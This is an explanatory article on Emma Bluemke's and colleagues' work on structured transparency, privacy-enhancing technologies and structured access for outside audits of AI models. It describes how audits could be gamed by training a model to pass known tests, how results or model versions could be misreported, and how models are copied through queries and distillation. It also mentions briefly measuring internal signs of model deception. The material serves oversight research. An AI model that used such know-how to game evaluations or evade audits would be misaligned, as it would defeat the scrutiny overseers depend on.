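# Emma Bluemke on structured access and privacy-preserving external scrutiny of AI models

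## Bluemke's work and the idea of structured transparency

External scrutiny of an AI system means examination by people outside the company that built it, such as academic researchers, auditors or regulators. A company may claim that its model treats ethnic groups alike or refuses to help build weapons. To check such claims, outsiders need some access to the model, and perhaps to records of how people use it. That access carries risks. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Usage records contain private conversations, and training methods are trade secrets. But if the company publishes only its own test results, outsiders have to trust its account of which model it tested and how. Governments that want to check on each other face a similar problem. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools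 could make AI governance credible without states or firms giving up their secrets.

Emma Bluemke is a researcher who has worked with OpenMined, an open-source community that builds privacy software, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. She and her co-authors argue that privacy-enhancing technologies could let an outsider run an agreed test on a private model and learn the result without receiving the model or its data. They think the same family of tools could also let the outsider confirm that the company ran the right test on the right model. They apply the idea to AI most directly in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues. The paper builds on structured transparency, an earlier and more general framework that began as a way of thinking about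 personal data. Nearly all of this writing has several authors, and no recording or transcript of a talk by Bluemke on the subject has been found, so the arguments belong to the group rather than to her alone.

### From medical scans to AI policy

Bluemke came to the subject from medical imaging. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Magnetic resonance imaging of oxygen nano-carriers for the treatment of hypoxic tumours*, she studied whether ordinary clinical MRI can detect the extra oxygen that tiny gas-filled bubbles deliver to tissue. Part of the work used patient data from two clinical trials. Such scans are a standard example of data that would help many researchers but that hospitals cannot simply hand over. Her first post for OpenMined, in August 2019, was about privacy in medical imaging. OpenMined's author page, *Emma Bluemke*, lists four more posts up to November 2020, mostly on ways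 to analyse data while it stays with its owner. GovAI's profile *Andrew Trask* describes Trask as a research scientist at DeepMind and the founder and leader of OpenMined, which it says has more than 5,000 members.

Bluemke's own voice is clearest in her September 2020 OpenMined post, *Companies have too much access to our data*, which describes two opposite failures. Companies collect far more personal information than their services need, which exposes people to theft and to manipulation by advertisers and political campaigns. Medical researchers, meanwhile, have too little data. Large public datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, had driven rapid progress in computer vision, but nobody can publish the world's patient records in the same way. Removing names doesn't protect patients well, because others can identify them by linking the anonymous dataset to public ones,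 and because a machine-learning model can infer a patient's age and sex from some medical images. Bluemke proposes sharing results while keeping the records where they are: "We can solve important problems while also preventing our data from being misused."

She then moved to GovAI. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, she led its research management for about two years and built its fellowship from a four-person cohort into a large training programme, then left for the AI company Anthropic in early 2024. During those years she also co-wrote a paper on openly releasing AI models, which warned that for some highly capable future models the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits. That conclusion makes her other line of work more valuable, because outsiders need another way to examine a model that a company should not publish.

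### Rules for the flow of information

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) set out the general framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Trask and Bluemke share first authorship, and Eric Drexler, who later became a co-author, proposed the name. In the paper, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. The secret ballot is an ancient example. When well run, it lets everyone learn the count without revealing how anyone voted. With a bomb-sniffing dog, a guard can likewise learn that a bag is safe without learning anything else about its contents.

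For such rules, Trask and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows in ways that suit its setting. A patient who describes an illness to a doctor expects the doctor to consult a specialist. If the same details reach the patient's employer, someone has broken the norms under which the patient spoke, even if nobody hacked anything. Nissenbaum's theory explains what goes wrong, but norms alone do little to stop it once the details are in a file that anyone can copy. Trask and colleagues ask how to enforce a flow whose purpose the parties have already settled. They leave aside which flows are ideal, since communities will disagree.

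They trace most of the difficulty to the copy problem. Once people share information, only law or social pressure limits what the recipient does with it. The bundling problem makes this worse, because it is often impossible to share one fact without sharing others. The standard example is a driver's licence. A doorman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to enter, but the card also shows a name, an address and an exact date of birth. The customer cannot cut out the date and show only that, because the rest of the card makes the date believable.

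A trusted third party who sees everything and reports only what others need to know can get around both problems, but this creates the recursive oversight problem. The third party knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so someone has to oversee it too. Similarly, a company that lets an auditor copy its model has to worry that the auditor will misuse the copy.

The 2020 text covers only these three problems. By March 2023 Bluemke and colleagues had added the edit problem, which is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. In March 2024 Trask, Bluemke and seven co-authors posted a revision of the 2020 paper that also includes all four problems and describes the bundling, edit and recursive oversight problems as amplifying the copy problem. The framework's five components stayed the same. The addition fills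 a gap, because the three original problems mostly concern information that leaks, while two of the five components concern information that may be false. An outside evaluator has to worry about falsehood at least as much as about leaks, because a company could quietly swap the model before the test.

### The five components and their tools

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance. They argue that most cases reduce to some combination of these. The techniques that provide them are called privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), and they let people use or check information while limiting what they learn from it. Trask and colleagues explain the five terms with the example of posting a letter, in which the letter is the data and carrying it is the computation.

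**Input privacy** means that someone can process information without being able to read it, as a mail carrier does with a letter in a sealed envelope. Under Trask and colleagues' stricter definition, the parties doing the computing don't learn the inputs, the intermediate values, or any output except one intended for them. An accountant working on paper has to see figures to add them up, but several PETs make it possible to compute on data without seeing it.

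Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input hidden. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients they have between them with a rare disease. A hospital with 12 such patients splits the number into three random pieces that add up to 12, say 50, −71 and 33. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, and they do the same with their own counts. Each hospital then adds the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, although no hospital has seen another's count. (Real protocols use remainders after division by a large number, so that a single piece reveals nothing at all.)

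Homomorphic encryption lets people compute on data without decrypting it, and only the key holder can read the result. It requires a lot of computation even for simple tasks. Multi-party computation requires less, but the parties have to exchange many more messages.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected part of a processor that hides data in use, even from the machine's owner, and can attest which code it is running. Using one is usually much faster than computing on encrypted data, but users have to trust the chip's design and manufacturer. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) sees potential in enclaves for monitoring AI but finds it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable.

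Federated learning, the technique closest to OpenMined's early work, trains a model on data held in many places by sending the model to the data. For example, a hospital keeps its scans on its own server and sends back only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about the scans, as Bluemke warned in her OpenMined post, so developers often add further protection.

**Output privacy** means that the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to the hidden inputs. In the letter example, it corresponds to leaving sensitive details out of the text. It is easy to confuse with input privacy. In the hospital example, if the total is 40, two of the hospitals can subtract their combined counts from it to find the third's. The total reveals that count even though the calculation itself leaked nothing.

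The main tool against this is differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to results. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M satisfies the basic form of the definition if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, the presence of one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent. Smaller values give more protection but make the results less accurate. The guarantee limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. This is a little weaker than what Trask and colleagues describe, a strict upper bound on the likelihood that someone could reverse-engineer a data point, because an attacker may already know a good deal from elsewhere. The guarantee also covers only one record among many, and hiding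 a hospital's entire count would take far more noise than hiding one patient.

The framework pairs privacy with verification because, under perfect secrecy on both sides, recipients would have no reason to believe the answer they received. **Input verification**, the signature on the letter, proves that what went into a computation came from the stated source or has the stated property. Its most striking tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With one, the customer at the door could prove that a licensing authority had signed a date of birth early enough to allow entry, without showing the doorman the date or the name, which are bundled together on the plastic card. Trask and colleagues considered input verification perhaps the most promising and least used part of the toolkit. However, a signature only shows who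 vouched for a fact, and the signer may have been wrong or dishonest.

**Output verification** is proof that the agreed computation was actually run. The letter's wax seal represents this imperfectly, because a seal shows only that nobody opened the letter on the way. Trask and colleagues concede that input and output verification are nearly the same when there is little computation to check. Their example of a tax auditor illustrates the idea better. Today the auditor has to read a company's accounts in detail to find fraud. With input privacy and output verification together, the auditor could run a few targeted tests for signs of fraud, see only the results, and still have proof that the tests ran correctly. This is their answer to recursive oversight, because the auditor no longer gains the knowledge that would make an overseer dangerous.

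**Flow governance** is control over who may change the rules. In the letter example, the letter travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. When several parties have a stake, a closer parallel is a deposit box that opens only with several keys. Secure multi-party computation can split control over data in the same way, so that nobody can act alone. This still depends on who shares control. For household energy data, Trask and colleagues suggest giving a share to groups such as environmental or privacy organisations, which they think are unlikely to collude against customers. They also think this case needs no verification, because nobody involved gains by corrupting the data.

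Of their examples, credit scoring is closest to the later proposal about AI. Banks keep their scoring formulas secret, partly to stop applicants from gaming them and partly to protect them from competitors, and borrowers cannot tell whether the formulas are fair. Trask and colleagues suggest that output verification could let outside auditors check whether a formula is fair while it stays private. Here the algorithm itself is secret, unlike in the medical example, where the patients' records are secret and the researcher's model can be sent to them.

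### What the authors do not promise

The 2020 paper presents a framework with worked illustrations, and Trask and colleagues report no trial of any of them. They write that the copy problem can never truly be solved, and arguably should not be. No cryptography can prevent someone who legitimately learns an answer from repeating it, but the tools can shrink the answer so that there is less to repeat. Trask and colleagues also observed that the field lacked the general-purpose programs that wide use would require, and Bluemke and colleagues repeated this word for word in 2023.

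The tools also do not prevent harmful uses of information. A company could train an algorithm on people's fully encrypted online activity, satisfy both kinds of privacy, and then use what it learned to manipulate those same people. Trask and colleagues therefore call the tools "morally agnostic" and insist that anyone describing an ideal flow of information say whom it is ideal for, since the people with the power to design a system may want something quite different from what its users want. This matters for audits too. If a company alone decides which questions an outsider may put to its model, the tools will enforce that decision whether or not it is fair.

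## How an outsider could test a model without receiving it

In March 2023 Bluemke and colleagues applied the five components to AI models, with external scrutiny as their main example. They mostly take for granted that researchers with many different interests should be able to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, biases and failures. Bluemke helped to make the fuller case for this in another paper eight months later.

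The simplest way to let everyone test a model is to publish its weights, but the company that does so gives up control of it. Competitors can copy the product. The company can no longer see how people use the model or stop a dangerous use, and a licence only lets it sue afterwards, if it finds out. Bluemke and colleagues also take up an objection from Elizabeth Seger, who has written on what it means to democratise AI. She argues that publication lets one company decide for everyone that a model with harmful uses should be free to all.

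Much then depends on how little access a tester needs. The AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman sorted what a developer can release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, including the ability to query it; material for judging its risks, such as the developer's own test results; and whatever someone would need to rebuild it, such as the training code. A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats people differently when only their names change needs many answers from it but doesn't need the training code. Open release provides all of this together. The idea that testers can manage with less is probably the least certain part of the argument. Someone studying why a model answers as it does may have to look inside it, and Bluemke and colleagues say only that limited access may be enough for some types of scrutiny.

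Bluemke and colleagues argue that privacy-enhancing technologies can let a company release only the information an audit needs. The closest parallel is federated learning, except that in an audit the company keeps the model and the outsider sends the test to it. The researchers describe what each of the five components of structured transparency could contribute, and say that the right mix depends on how far the parties trust each other. But they don't work through a complete audit, and the one project they cite, on recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft, was only starting when they wrote.

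### An invented audit, step by step

The following example is invented. An auditor has written 1,000 questions that ask for help with making dangerous chemicals. A marking program judges each answer, and the model fails a question if it gives real help. The questions have to stay secret, because a lab that knew them could train its model to refuse those 1,000 and nothing else. The lab, for its part, won't hand over the model's weights. The audit could run like this:

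1. The lab commits to a model version. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. The auditor does the same with the questions. This is input verification, and it prevents either side from quietly swapping its file later.
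2. Both sides agree on the code. They read the test program and check that it puts each question to the model, marks the answers, counts the failures and outputs one number. The lab makes sure that the program cannot smuggle out the weights, and the auditor makes sure that it cannot save the questions. Neither side may change it alone, which is flow governance. They could also require a regulator's consent to any change.
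3. The program runs out of both parties' sight, in a secure enclave. Each side encrypts its file so that only the enclave can open it. This is input privacy.
4. The chip proves what ran. It signs a statement that contains the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program, together with the result. Anyone can compare these with the fingerprints from the earlier steps. This is output verification.
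5. The enclave releases only the failure rate, say 3.7 per cent, and erases everything else. This is meant to provide output privacy.

At the end, the auditor knows the failure rate and which version of the model it applies to, but hasn't seen the weights or any of the answers. The lab also knows the rate, but hasn't seen the questions. A member of the public can check the signed statement, provided they trust the maker of the chip, but the statement doesn't show whether the questions were good.

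In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype of nearly this sequence, using a small Llama model in Amazon's enclaves. The auditor and a regulator agree on the code and questions, and the enclave isolates the test program so that malicious code in it cannot tamper with the proof. These enclaves run on ordinary processors, and processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in one cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

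### What a single score gives away

Releasing only a failure rate may still reveal which questions the model failed. Suppose the model fails 37 of the 1,000 questions. The auditor asks for a second run without question 714, and the model fails 36 of 999. If the model answers consistently, it must have failed question 714. By leaving out each of the other questions in turn, the auditor could rebuild the whole list of failures, which is a list of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork describes the same trick with a medical database, where two counts of large groups together reveal whether one patient has the sickle cell trait.

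With differential privacy, the program adds random noise to the count before releasing it. The amount depends on the count's sensitivity, which is the most that any one question can change it (here 1), and on the ε that the parties choose. The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of noise z is

p(z) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b), where b = sensitivity / ε.

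At ε = 0.5 the scale b is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The average size of the noise equals b, so the published count is off by two questions on average, or 0.2 percentage points. This reduces accuracy only a little, because a rate near 3.7 per cent would typically vary by about 0.6 points anyway, depending on which 1,000 questions the auditor happened to write.

With fresh noise in both runs, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 4, four times the true difference of 1. The definition of differential privacy sets a firmer limit, because no result can shift an auditor's odds by more than a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65. An auditor who began by thinking a pass and a failure on question 714 equally likely could therefore become at most 62 per cent sure of either.

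Repetition weakens the protection. If the auditor could order the same run 100 times, averaging the results would cancel most of the noise and usually reveal the exact count. The parties therefore have to limit the number of runs in advance and divide the total ε among them. By Dwork's formula, ten runs under a total ε of 0.5 each need noise of scale 20, which means an average error of two percentage points. Noise is also poorly suited to tests where even one failure would be alarming, such as whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, because it hides the difference between zero failures and one.

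All this protects single records, in this case the outcome of one question, but it does not by itself stop someone from copying the model's behaviour. Bluemke and colleagues write that output privacy techniques, mainly differential privacy, could let owners prevent people from reverse-engineering a model through its outputs. This claim is too strong. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which reports attacks on commercial machine-learning services, had already given a counterexample. A training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero satisfies differential privacy, since no one's record affects the result, yet anyone who can query the model can work out its weights. The study also attacked real models. With an average of 827 queries, and seeing only the label the model chose each time, the attackers built copies of simple linear models that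 agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of tested inputs. Applying differential privacy to the weights themselves might help, but the study left open how to do that.

The gap hardly matters in the invented audit, because one failure rate contains almost no information about billions of weights, but it does matter when testers see each of the model's answers. Schnabl and colleagues admit that their enclave does not stop users from copying a model by prompting it. A lab is therefore safest when it releases only the narrowest result, but that result is the least useful to a tester who wants to know what went wrong.

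### Other uses and the case for common standards

A lab could pass an audit and then sell a different model. To prevent this, Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public register of audited models, with cryptographic proof that a given answer came from one of them. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave won't load a model whose fingerprint doesn't match the audited one, and it signs each answer together with the model's audit score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving at the time had been properly audited.

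Bluemke and colleagues briefly describe other uses for privacy tools, including safety monitoring. The owner of a model in a therapy app needs to know whether the model follows its guidelines, and privacy tools could let the owner check this without seeing anyone's conversations. Parties that pool data or computing power could also share control over how people use the resulting model. Groups of data owners could bargain with a developer, for instance by providing data only if the developer agrees to share information about accidents. Bluemke and colleagues also want a way to prove that someone who reports an accident anonymously really works at a given institution. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, people posted screenshots of its odd behaviour on Twitter, but some had doctored theirs, which obscured the real problems.

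The most ambitious use is a network for "regulatory markets", an approach to AI regulation proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Different interest groups would submit tests, the model's owner would run them on its own servers, and the testers would receive the results with proof. Developers could then look up whether a version of a model had passed for a particular purpose, such as talking to children in an education app. Quick retesting would be a large part of the appeal, since companies often change their models.

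These uses need much of the same software, which is why Bluemke and colleagues argue for acting early. A customer can check that a model has passed an audit only if the auditor recorded the result in a form the customer's software can read. They compare this to the internet, where open standards that nobody owns let different devices and services work together. Start-ups were already selling AI-auditing software in 2023. If each built a closed system, oversight could have gaps or single points of failure, or one firm could in effect own AI governance. The worry is reasonable, although standards are hard to write for immature tools. Even differential privacy, which the US standards agency NIST calls relatively mature, had no official guidelines for judging vendors' claims until NIST finished its own in 2025.

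### What experts supported in 2023

Bluemke has also worked on whether companies should have to accept audits and who should carry them out, which a protocol for private audits doesn't settle. She co-wrote, with six others, a GovAI survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere what the companies trying to build AGI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, rating 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

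Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that these companies should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. Forty-three agreed strongly, and the mean score was 1.80. Outside audits of a company's governance were supported by 86.5 per cent of the 37 people who rated that statement, and 84.3 per cent of all 51 supported giving independent researchers API access to deployed models.

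The survey recorded opinions in a small field during one spring. The team chose people it knew to be experts, and 25 of the 51 respondents worked at the companies in question. The respondents who agreed to be named include Trask and Toby Shevlane, who have both proposed ways to give outsiders access to models. Schuett and colleagues suspect that broad wording raised agreement, and the statement on audits doesn't specify what an auditor would see. None of the 50 statements covered privacy-enhancing technologies, though one respondent suggested adding privacy-preserving methods for auditing. Participants at a workshop held during the survey raised the open question of how to allow scrutiny without revealing sensitive information.

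Later proposals are more specific about access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. OpenAI has described giving outside assessors access under security controls.

### Six requirements for useful scrutiny

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, November 2023) examines what makes an audit worth having. Bluemke was the sixth of its ten authors. The paper first argues that a company's own reports are not enough. Tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and even an honest developer is unlikely to find every important flaw in a large language model. But poor scrutiny can create false confidence. Outside auditors failed to report fraud at the energy company Enron. They were too close to its management and worked to formulaic standards, and the committee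 overseeing them lacked expertise and resources.

The paper's framework, ASPIRE, takes its name from six requirements: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Only access is mainly technical, and the invented audit would not fully meet several of the others.

Anderljung and colleagues use "searching attitude" to mean that testers should hunt for problems nobody has thought of, more like scientists than like auditors with a checklist. Fixed tests are easier to game, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Keeping the 1,000 questions secret makes gaming harder, but an auditor who sees only a failure rate cannot notice a strange answer and follow it up. Anderljung and colleagues propose that several independent teams compete to expose a model's flaws, with legal protection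 for those who act in good faith.

Scrutiny is independent only if the company gives up some control over who chooses and pays the testers, what they may ask, how much access they get and what happens to their findings. Cryptography cannot make the company give up that control, even if its proofs are flawless.

The remaining requirements take money and time. Scrutiny should increase with a model's abilities, its novelty and the number of people it could affect, just as aviation authorities examine a new aircraft more closely than a modified one. Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least six months of outside testing for the leading models of the day, about as long as OpenAI's GPT-4 was evaluated before its release. Testers also need rare knowledge, which for biological weapons perhaps only a few government bodies have. The testing is useful only if regulators or the public can act on what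 the testers find.

One of the paper's thirteen policy recommendations is to support privacy-enhancing technologies and tools for structured access. The paper recommends giving testers much more than a failure rate. They should be able to sample the model many times, retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities, and query a version without safeguards. They may also need to examine its internal workings and learn what data it was trained on. Anderljung and colleagues accept that giving testers more access makes it more likely that the model, or the knowledge needed to build a similar one, will leak.

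## Shevlane's structured access and later proposals for outside evaluators

OpenAI faced the trade-off between access and leaks in 2020, when it released the language model GPT-3. It kept the model on its own servers and let approved users send text to it through an API. It did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use a downloadable model to mass-produce disinformation. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, treated GPT-3 as an early case of a general method. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The developer wants to prevent people from using the system harmfully and from getting around that restriction by altering or rebuilding the system.

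### Controls on use and controls on copying

Use controls determine who may use a system and for what purposes. Some are built into the software, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, and others are procedures. To prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to use the model for diagnosis. OpenAI screened uses of GPT-3 this way, allowing keyword extraction, banning spam, and judging proposals for writing social media posts case by case.

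Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the controls on use. Anyone with the weights could remove a restriction, and anyone with the training code and data could build a version without it, so the obvious control is to publish none of these. But some models have to run on the user's own machine, like one in a self-driving car that can't count on an internet connection. Developers then have weaker options, such as adding weights that make the model malfunction if anyone changes it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle and prefers the cloud, where a developer can watch how people use the model, change the rules and cut off users who break them.

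The method works because a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the model file, and a suitable computer can run it to write essays or sort posts by political leaning. A developer can let others use the model without giving them the file, much as a keycard gives access to certain rooms of a building.

Sharing only part of the file works badly, as Microsoft's researchers found with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. Users could get no text from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane concludes that no amount of "how to" information tells people enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Facts are easier to divide. For example,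 a government can announce how many nuclear warheads it has without revealing anything else about them.

Developers also can't take back information they have shared, and recipients can pass it on. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

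### Knowing about a model and doing things with it

Shevlane says that structured transparency governs what someone knows about an AI system, while structured access goes further by also governing what they can do with it. The distinction is not quite that clean, since the 2020 definition of structured transparency also covers what people may do with the knowledge they gain. Still, people can do a lot of harm with a model without learning anything about it. Someone who uses a model to write 10,000 scam emails may have no idea how it works. Rules about knowledge of the model wouldn't stop that person, but a ban on suspicious accounts might. An auditor, by contrast, wants to learn something about the model, such as how often it agrees to write scam emails.

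Shevlane is mainly concerned with users who might misuse a model, and gives the developer ways to stop them. Bluemke and colleagues share that concern, but also want to protect outsiders from a developer who might misreport what it tested. Their proof techniques let outsiders check the developer's claims, which limits on use do not.

Both ideas came from the same small group of researchers. Shevlane's chapter quotes the 2020 paper by Trask, Bluemke and others and recommends its techniques for use within structured access. Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote that paper and its 2023 successor, commented on the chapter, as did Eric Drexler. Bluemke and colleagues cite the chapter and a shorter post about it, and they thank Shevlane for input. These citations show influence but are not independent support for either idea.

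The overlap is clearest where Shevlane discusses researchers who want to study a private model's inner workings. A researcher could write a program that automates the analysis and upload it to the developer, who would run it on the model and send back the results. In the shorter post, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane compares this to the privacy-preserving analysis of health data and names OpenMined as a group already building the infrastructure.

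This arrangement has most of the features of the invented audit in the previous section, but not the proof. Suppose the researcher's program counts how often some internal sign of deception appears across 5,000 prompts, and the developer reports 12 cases. The developer may have run the program on last month's version of the model, by accident or on purpose, or changed the number afterwards. Input verification would expose the wrong version, and output verification would expose the changed number. A full solution also has to hide the program from the developer, as the invented audit hid its questions. Later writers call this protection of both sides "mutual privacy".

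### Does API access solve the copy problem?

Bluemke and colleagues make a stronger claim for structured access than Shevlane did. They write that API access "solves the copy and bundling problems", because the owner gives testers what they need to evaluate the model but keeps the weights. This is right for the weights, at least while the developer's servers stay secure. A tester can query the model without being able to run it elsewhere, and the owner can withdraw access if the model turns out to be dangerous.

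But the answers leave the server, and people can copy them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so that the new model picks up some of the other's abilities without the developer needing access to its weights. Shevlane's chapter had already listed this threat and suggested limiting the number of queries. Bluemke and colleagues also saw the problem, and suggested that an owner might use encryption to stop people from reverse-engineering a model from its outputs. However, Shevlane's survey describes the two technical papers they cite for this as ways to encrypt the weights, so that the model performs well only with a secret key. This protects the weights if someone steals them, but it can't protect the answers because users have to be able to read them.

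In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but allege that the companies broke the American firms' terms of use and spread their requests over many providers, accounts and proxies so that no single provider would notice. If so, a limit on queries per user would have done little to stop them.

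An audit is a much smaller risk, because 1,000 questions sent under contract yield a poor training set compared with millions of exchanges, and the developer knows who is asking. But serious evaluations also need many queries, and a limit strict enough to hinder a copier can leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Evaluators also like to see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, because it makes their measurements more precise. Attackers, however, have used these probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's size and design. API access therefore reduces the bundling problem, but how much depends on what the interface returns.

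The claim by Bluemke and colleagues leaves out the edit problem, and an ordinary API doesn't solve it. The tester sees a model's name and some text, and has to trust that the text came from that model. Confusion can ruin research even when no one means to deceive, as in two cases that Bucknall and Trager (2023) describe in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. In one, a researcher explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, the researcher learned from several credible sources that the developer hadn't, which made the explanation irrelevant. In the other, a team gave up comparing two groups of models because it couldn't tell whether the two groups shared the same underlying model. A signed statement of the model's version would have helped only if it also included how the developer had trained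 the model.

### Who holds the power

Structured access lets the developer decide who may use and study a model. Shevlane considers the objection that this concentrates power in companies, which have a commercial interest in selling access and may not have to account for their decisions. The first reply is that others could make these decisions. Governments could set rules about which AI capabilities a company may offer to whom, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. They could also require companies to let outside researchers run tests. Shevlane suggests a shared hub, a kind of GitHub for structured access, where a body of experts would apply the same standards to models from many developers.

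The second part questions whether open release spreads power at all. Publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives no one a say in how others use it. Publication can therefore make it harder to democratise AI, if that means letting people decide together what the technology is for. Wide availability also doesn't necessarily help the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but the police gain most from them because they have the legal authority to make arrests. Likewise, employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their bosses.

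This is a good answer to people who think publication is the solution, but it only partly answers the objection. A researcher whose work might embarrass a company still needs that company's permission until someone outside the company sets the rules, and Shevlane's shared bodies and legal standards were only proposals. Four years later Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access and described companies' decisions as ad hoc.

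Bluemke also approached the question through work on open release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023), whose more than twenty authors include Bluemke, Garfinkel and Ben Bucknall, gave the warning mentioned earlier that publishing some future models could do more harm than good. Its subtitle refers to "alternative methods for pursuing open-source objectives", which treats publication as a means to other ends, one of which is outside scrutiny. Shevlane's argument about power fits well with this, though it doesn't specify how much access an alternative to publication has to include.

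### What researchers told Bucknall and Trager

Bucknall and Robert Trager started from structured access and asked what "minimally sufficient access" would be for different kinds of safety research. They sorted access into five types: prompting a model, retraining it on new examples (fine-tuning), looking at its internal workings, changing those workings, and having background information such as the training data. They checked which types researchers had used in 66 safety papers published since 2020, and interviewed 12 researchers. They thank Shevlane and Bluemke for their help.

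Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Academics relied mostly on openly released models, and only six of the 66 papers depended on an API alone. Five of those six were evaluations, which measure what a model does, and none was about interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model works inside. The search began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so these counts exaggerate the companies' share. They also can't include studies that nobody was able to carry out. In interviews, which partly fill that gap, seven researchers, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on.

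In 2023, researchers thought prompts and answers were enough for many evaluations, provided they could automate them. Interpretability researchers wanted access to nearly everything. They disagreed about whether something like Shevlane's uploaded program could meet their needs. One thought they could map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing the numbers involved. Another objected that even such a map would reveal a lot about the model's architecture.

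Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" for researchers they have reason to trust. It would identify the model in use and provide some information about how the company trained it. Older versions of models would stay available so that others could repeat experiments, and researchers could fine-tune models and compare related ones of different sizes. The proposal leaves out direct access to a model's internals because they are very sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. An independent board could decide which researchers get access and what kind.

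Bucknall and Trager suggest three ways to limit leaks: using privacy-enhancing technologies, granting deeper access only to more trusted people, and setting up an independent organisation to manage access. They cite the proposal by Bluemke and colleagues under the name "federated evaluations", but use only the privacy half of it. The researchers in their study wanted to know which model they were talking to, and Bucknall and Trager suggest that the company tell them.

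### Access levels and security controls in 2026

By 2026 outside evaluations had become a regular part of how leading companies judged whether a model was safe to release, but access remained patchy. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. To address this, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators who test whether a model could, for example, help with weapons or cyberattacks. Each level includes everything in the one before.

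| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Put prompts to it and read its answers and written reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off filters | Topics in and left out of the training data; standing instructions to the model; safety measures | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune it on their own data; see the probabilities behind its answers | Settings of the released system; how the company ran its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
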